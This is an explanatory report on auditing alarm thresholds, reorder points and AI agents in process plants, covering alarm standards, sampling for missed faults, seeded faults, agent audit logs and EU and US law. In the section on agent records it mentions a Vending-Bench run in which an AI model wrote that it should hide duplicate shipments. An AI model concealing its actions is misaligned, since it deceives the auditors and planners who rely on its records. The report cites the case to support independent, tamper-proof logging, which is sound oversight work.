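Of these proposals, planted errors are the closest to something researchers have tested. The students in Bahner's and Reichenbach's studies became more careful after experiencing failures. Unlike those failures, planted errors would appear during real work. For example, the system could occasionally propose ordering a truckload of resin when the silo is full. If the planner approved the order, the software would cancel it before it reached the supplier and tell the planner about the mistake.

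Planted errors could also make people take real ones less seriously. Suppose one genuine proposal in 200 is wrong and the plant adds four planted errors for every 200. Four out of five errors the planner finds are then tests, and the planner may stop asking why the stock record is wrong. The plant can reduce this risk by requiring the same report for every error and revealing only afterwards which ones were planted. The risk is harder to accept for alarms that protect people, so planted failures involving those alarms belong on the simulator. An operator who mistakes a real alarm for a test may lose the few minutes available to respond.

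## How are thresholds and automated decisions audited, and what do standards and laws require?

An audit compares the intended results of a threshold or an automated decision with the actual results. Thresholds can go wrong slowly as sensors age, suppliers change and staff adjust settings, and a planted error may not reveal this because it tests only one reviewer on one day. Voluntary standards describe in some detail how to audit alarms. Few laws require anything similar for reorders or AI agents, and the main European duties on human oversight of AI do not apply yet.

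### The alarm-management cycle

The main alarm standard for process plants is ISA-18.2, which ISA issued in 2009 and updated in 2016. Its international counterpart is IEC 62682. Both describe a cycle that starts with an alarm philosophy, a document in which the company defines what counts as an alarm, explains how teams set priorities and names the people who may change a limit. Engineers then list possible alarms, rationalise them, and design and install the ones they keep. While the system runs, the plant monitors, maintains and audits it, and controls changes to it. The audit may lead the company to rewrite the philosophy.

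A plant with twenty-year-old alarms can also start the cycle at monitoring or audit, for example by counting this month's alarms before it writes anything down. ISA (2022) distinguishes three kinds of check. Monitoring measures quantities such as alarms per hour. Assessment compares those measurements and more subjective information with the plant's goals. An audit also examines how people run the system, including whether they follow the procedure for changing a limit. A plant with an excellent alarm rate can therefore fail an audit if operators achieved that rate by raising limits without following the procedure.

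According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), it is often unclear at existing sites why an alarm exists. Audits of older plants often stall on this question. The Centre suggests testing proposed changes by working out how the alarms of the past month or year would have looked under the new settings. This shows how many alarms would disappear. To find out whether operators would have missed them, the team also has to look at what operators did after each one.

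EEMUA's guide, whose first edition supplied the usual alarm-rate benchmarks, reached its fourth edition in 2024. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) uses the IEC 62682 cycle and goes well beyond alarm rates. It covers alarms that need especially strict management, control rooms that are remote or unoccupied, limits that change with the product recipe, and work with a partly failed alarm system. It deals with the competence of supervisors and plant managers as well as operators. It also treats alerts and prompts separately from alarms. (EEMUA keeps the word "alert" for messages that are not alarms.)

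These documents cover alarms for operators, but a plant can use the same cycle for a reorder point or an agent's approval limit. Both also need a recorded reason, an owner, a procedure for changes and regular checks.

### An audit of one threshold

Engineers set the high-level alarm on the vessel described earlier at 77 per cent so that the operator would have time to respond before the interlock acts at 90 per cent. The following invented example shows what an auditor might find three years later.

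| Question | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Why did engineers choose this limit? | 77 per cent leaves 11 minutes for the response |
| What is the limit now? | 80 per cent; a night-shift operator raised it 14 months ago and gave the reason as "nuisance" |
| How often did the alarm sound in the past year? | 40 times |
| What did operators do? | Opened the drain valve 28 times; only acknowledged the alarm 12 times |
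| What happened next? | The level fell in time in 34 cases; the interlock stopped the unit in 6 |

This seemingly small change cut the guaranteed response time from 11 minutes to eight, and nobody recorded the reduction. Suppose an operator opened the valve before each of the six shutdowns, but too late to prevent it. If the operators took no more than 11 minutes to respond, the old limit of 77 per cent would have prevented the shutdowns. If they took 15, restoring that limit would not be enough, and the engineers' estimate of the response time was wrong.

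If the level turned back by itself in all 12 alarms that needed no action, the operator had reason to call the alarm a nuisance. A steadier inflow might prevent these alarms without reducing the time available to respond.

An auditor could not have answered all these questions from an alarm log alone, because it mainly records when an alarm sounded and when someone acknowledged it. The auditor also needs the control system's record of valve movements and the stored level measurements. ISA's technical report on monitoring does not cover the analysis of operators' actions and process data, so a plant that followed only that report could count its alarms for years without learning whether operators responded in time.

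For the flame-retardant resin, the recorded reason for the 419 kg reorder point is a nine-day delivery time. An auditor can compare that with the last ten delivery notes without waiting for a shortage. The auditor can also check the planner's overrides. If the planner has brought forward eight of the last ten orders because the supplier is slow, someone should have corrected the recorded delivery time months ago. Until someone does, the line may run out of resin when the planner is on holiday.

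### What did the system not report?

An alert log contains only events that crossed a threshold, so auditors can use it to find false alarms but not misses. To look for misses, a plant also has to keep its suppressed events, which the system detected but did not report, for example because a reading stayed just under the limit or an operator had temporarily hidden the alarm. The record should include the reason each event was suppressed, since an event that a filter removed by mistake needs a different correction from one that fell below a badly chosen limit.

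The cheapest check is to list every worn bearing that technicians found in the past year, including those that seized, and look up whether the software had raised an alert for each. If 12 of 20 had no alert, the software detects far fewer than the 95 per cent assumed earlier. The list must include bearings that technicians replaced before they seized, because these include the ones the software detected. Leaving them out would make the software look worse than it is.

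This check cannot find faults that nobody has discovered yet. For those, someone has to examine a sample of the suppressed events.

Suppose the software suppressed 20,000 events last year. An auditor picks 300 at random, has each one examined, and finds no real fault. That does not show that there were none. If 1 per cent of the suppressed events were real faults, the chance of picking 300 without finding one would be

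0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5 per cent. The auditor therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean 200 missed faults among the 20,000. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for this. When a random sample of *n* contains no faults, the true rate could still be about 3/*n*.

| Events examined, with no fault found | Missed faults there could still be among 20,000 | Work at five minutes each |
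|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 200 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | About 60 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | About 20 | 250 hours |

If the 300 include one real fault, the best estimate is 67 missed faults, but there could be about 315. These figures assume that the examiner recognises every real fault. If they recognise only 80 per cent, 300 clean results are worth at most 240, and the number of faults that could have been missed rises from 200 to 250. The events must also come from the whole year and all the pumps, because 300 readings from one pump in one quiet week would be weak evidence about the others.

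When misses are very rare, simple random sampling becomes impractical. In the earlier example of the pump software, 25 of the 94,550 checks without an alert involved a worn bearing. An auditor would have to examine about 10,700 of these checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one miss. Sampling where misses are likely is more efficient. If 2,000 of the checks scored just below the threshold and included 20 of the 25 misses, a random sample of 300 from that group would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one.

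Some of the sample should still come from low-scoring recordings. A loose sensor, for example, gives readings that look healthier than those of a good bearing, so they would never be among the near misses.

### Test faults and drift

A plant can also measure how many faults its system and staff catch by deliberately introducing errors, known as seeded faults. For example, engineers could mix 60 old recordings of bearings that proved to be worn into the pump software's daily input.

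| Step | Faults still in the process |
|---|---|
| Engineers insert recordings | 60 |
| The software raises an alert | 54 |
| The analyst opens the recording | 50 |
| The analyst orders an inspection | 45 |

Together, the software and the analyst catch 75 per cent of the faults. As the table shows, the software missed six of the others, and the analyst never opened four and wrongly dismissed five. With only 60 recordings, the true figure could be from about 62 to 85 per cent. The 75 per cent estimate is probably also too high, because old recordings of known faults leave out faults that nobody ever recognised.

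Tests of physical devices should end with a check that the device is back in service. Such a check would have exposed the disabled switch at Buncefield.

A system that passes a test can still become less accurate as the plant changes, for example when new pumps run at a different speed from the ones in the training data. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest monitoring an AI system's output with statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual range.

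Charting the number of alerts each day reveals some failures but not others. In the plant with 1,000 pumps, the software raises about 55 alerts a day, and chance alone could move that count between roughly 33 and 77. Nearly all of these alerts are false, so if the software stopped detecting worn bearings altogether, the count would fall only to about 50 and the chart would look normal. A count can expose a broken data link or a sudden rise in false alerts, but the plant needs seeded faults or inspection results to notice that the true alerts have stopped.

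Engineers can also run the same set of test recordings through the software after every update. Because the recordings stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the software, and the test cannot reveal changes in the pumps. To detect those changes, engineers need recent recordings from pumps that technicians have since inspected.

The agencies also advise owners to decide in advance when to go back to a system without AI. The moulding plant might return to a fixed vibration limit and monthly inspections if the software catches fewer than 80 per cent of seeded faults. Agreeing on such a figure is easier before anyone has a reason to defend the software.

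### What does a high approval rate prove?

An approval rate of 97 per cent fits both a good agent and an inattentive planner, as these two invented cases show.

| | Good agent, careful planner | Poor agent, hurried planner |
|---|---|---|
| Orders proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Orders rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong orders proposed | 32 | 120 |
| Wrong orders rejected | 29 | 12 |
| Wrong orders approved | 3 | 108 |

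An auditor can easily find the difference by checking approved orders. In a random sample of 100, the auditor would expect no wrong orders, or perhaps one, in the first case and about 11 in the second. Someone other than the planner should judge the sample, preferably without knowing which orders the planner approved.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. A planner who changes 30 per cent of orders may be correcting an outdated delivery time or adding stock out of nervousness. The auditor can use actual deliveries and resin use to estimate what would have happened if the original orders had been placed. The estimate is uncertain because the supplier might have handled those orders differently.

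Managers should not turn either rate into a target. A planner told to reject at least 5 per cent of orders will probably reject that many, but not necessarily the ones that are wrong.

### What should the record of an AI agent contain?

An auditor can often reconstruct a script's decision from the rule and the data, but an agent's record has to contain much more. The record for a resin order might look like this.

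| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The stock record, open orders and supplier's email, as the agent read them at 02.14 |
| Version | The model, its instructions and its tools on that date |
| Proposal | 1,000 kg for delivery on 14 March, with the agent's stated reason and confidence |
| Automatic check | The order passed the limits on size and price; the storage check returned "unknown" |
| Human response | The planner's name, what the screen showed, the decision, the reason and the time |
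| Result | What the system sent to the supplier, and when the resin arrived |

The audit record needs to include the inputs as they were when the agent made its proposal. Someone may correct the stock figure the next day, and an auditor who sees only the corrected figure may blame the agent for an error in its data. The record also needs to include the proposal itself. As CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate note, developers usually build some randomness into language models, so running the model again may produce a different proposal.

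The agencies recommend that an AI system have its own identity in the log, distinct from those of people and other machines. If an agent uses the planner's account, the log will show the planner placing orders they never saw. The log should also record when the agent checked the stock and decided not to order, since that decision can stop the production line.

Separate software should write the record, and the agent should not be able to change it, because an agent's own notes are not a reliable log. In one Vending-Bench run, for example, Grok 4.7 wrote that it should hide duplicate shipments. The record should also include the agent's stated reason, which the auditor should check against the inputs.

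### The EU AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU AI Act, the EU Machinery Regulation and the US process-safety rules are binding law. ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 are voluntary unless a law, contract or permit makes them compulsory.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act deal directly with the oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a plant, to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell workers before using it at work. The organisation must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That could be too short for an audit of bearing alerts, because a bearing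 may take longer to fail.

Article 14 does not specify how many wrong recommendations a person must catch. A supplier might try to meet the duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning, but students in Manzey's research often followed wrong advice despite a warning. Tests with the plant's own staff would be much more convincing evidence.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an agent might well count as such a change.

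Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires any company in the EU that uses AI at work, including the moulding plant, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The EU weakened this duty in 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge.

### Which plants does the high-risk list cover?

Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as well as in road traffic and digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this rule as applying only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity.

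| Covered, if the operator is a designated critical entity | Left out of this part of the list |
|---|---|
| Drinking water and waste water | Oil refineries, pipelines and storage |
| Natural gas production, treatment, storage and supply | Hydrogen production and storage |
| District heating and cooling | Nuclear energy production |
| Electricity generation and networks | Chemical, paper, pharmaceutical and electronics plants |

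The explosions at Milford Haven and Buncefield and the fire near Toledo happened at oil sites, which the list leaves out. A separate law, the Seveso III Directive, requires operators of EU sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to have a policy for preventing major accidents.

Even at a designated waterworks or power station, whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The draft includes AI that detects abnormal behaviour, or maintenance needs that could lead directly to physical harm. But it excludes a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because independent safety systems continue to work without it. Its examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile, because it classes AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support critical decisions as high-risk, but not AI that finds anomalies for an operator to check.

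The draft also predates the July amendments. The European Union has since decided that software used only for optimisation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that optimises a boiler's set points could therefore count as a safety component if a wrong set point could injure someone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

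The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a supplier cannot take a system out of that category simply by adding a person who approves its output. The Commission also treats several linked agents as one system if together they serve a purpose on the high-risk list.

Ordinary factories may still come under the Act in other ways. An AI safety component in a product such as a pressure vessel or equipment for explosive atmospheres can be high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance in Annex III, so a plant that used AI to score how carefully each operator answers alerts could have a high-risk system, even if the software that sends the alerts is not high-risk.

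### Machinery and US process safety

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the older Machinery Directive and applies mainly to those who make and sell machines. As adopted, its main rules take effect in January 2027. The adopted text requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change by itself. Machines with such behaviour must be able to record their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For all safety software, a record of the versions installed must remain available for five years. Both records would help an auditor, although the regulation requires them mainly so that authorities can check whether the machine complies.

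The 2026 amendments moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. The European Union has instead told the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, including ones on human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. The list of articles to match leaves out Article 26, which contains the user's duty to assign competent people to oversight. The manufacturer of a moulding machine will therefore have to design it for oversight, but the plant that uses it will not have that specific duty, although general workplace safety law still applies.

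In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a process-safety rule since 1992. It covers plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. These plants must analyse their hazards, write down operating limits and the consequences of exceeding them, control changes, and audit their compliance at least every three years. However, the rule exempts flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks without refrigeration, so a fuel depot like Buncefield could fall largely outside it.

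OSHA's rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Engineers commonly count ISA-18.2 as one of these practices, although the rule does not name it. A plant may use another sound method, but an inspector could ask a plant that ignores the standard what it does instead.

The rule on changes may have more effect on daily work. Employers must review how a change would affect safety before making it, and OSHA's non-binding appendix counts revisions to alarms, interlocks and computer programs as changes. At a plant covered by the rule, the night-shift operator who raised the vessel's alarm limit from 77 to 80 per cent should probably have obtained a documented review first.

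### Guidance on AI close to the equipment

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published their voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. It is aimed at owners of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice would suit any plant.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual operation. Under this advice, an agent would not be allowed to replace an interlock, but it could propose a recovery plan, as in the designs by Vyas and colleagues, if a person or conventional safety system makes the final decision.

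CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate also recommend that contracts require suppliers to explain which AI features a product contains, and that suppliers disclose any sign that the AI may give improper advice. They say owners should be able to switch AI features off under agreed conditions. These terms matter because a plant can't audit a model it doesn't know it has. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly cover office and business computing, so auditors have no established standard for an agent in a control room.

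The guidance includes a fictional example of an AI system that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner wants false alarms to be rare, and will judge the system by whether it cuts downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. Downtime could fall for other reasons, such as a mild winter or newer generators. The example also sets no minimum share of real failures that the system must catch, so a plant that copied it would need to add one.
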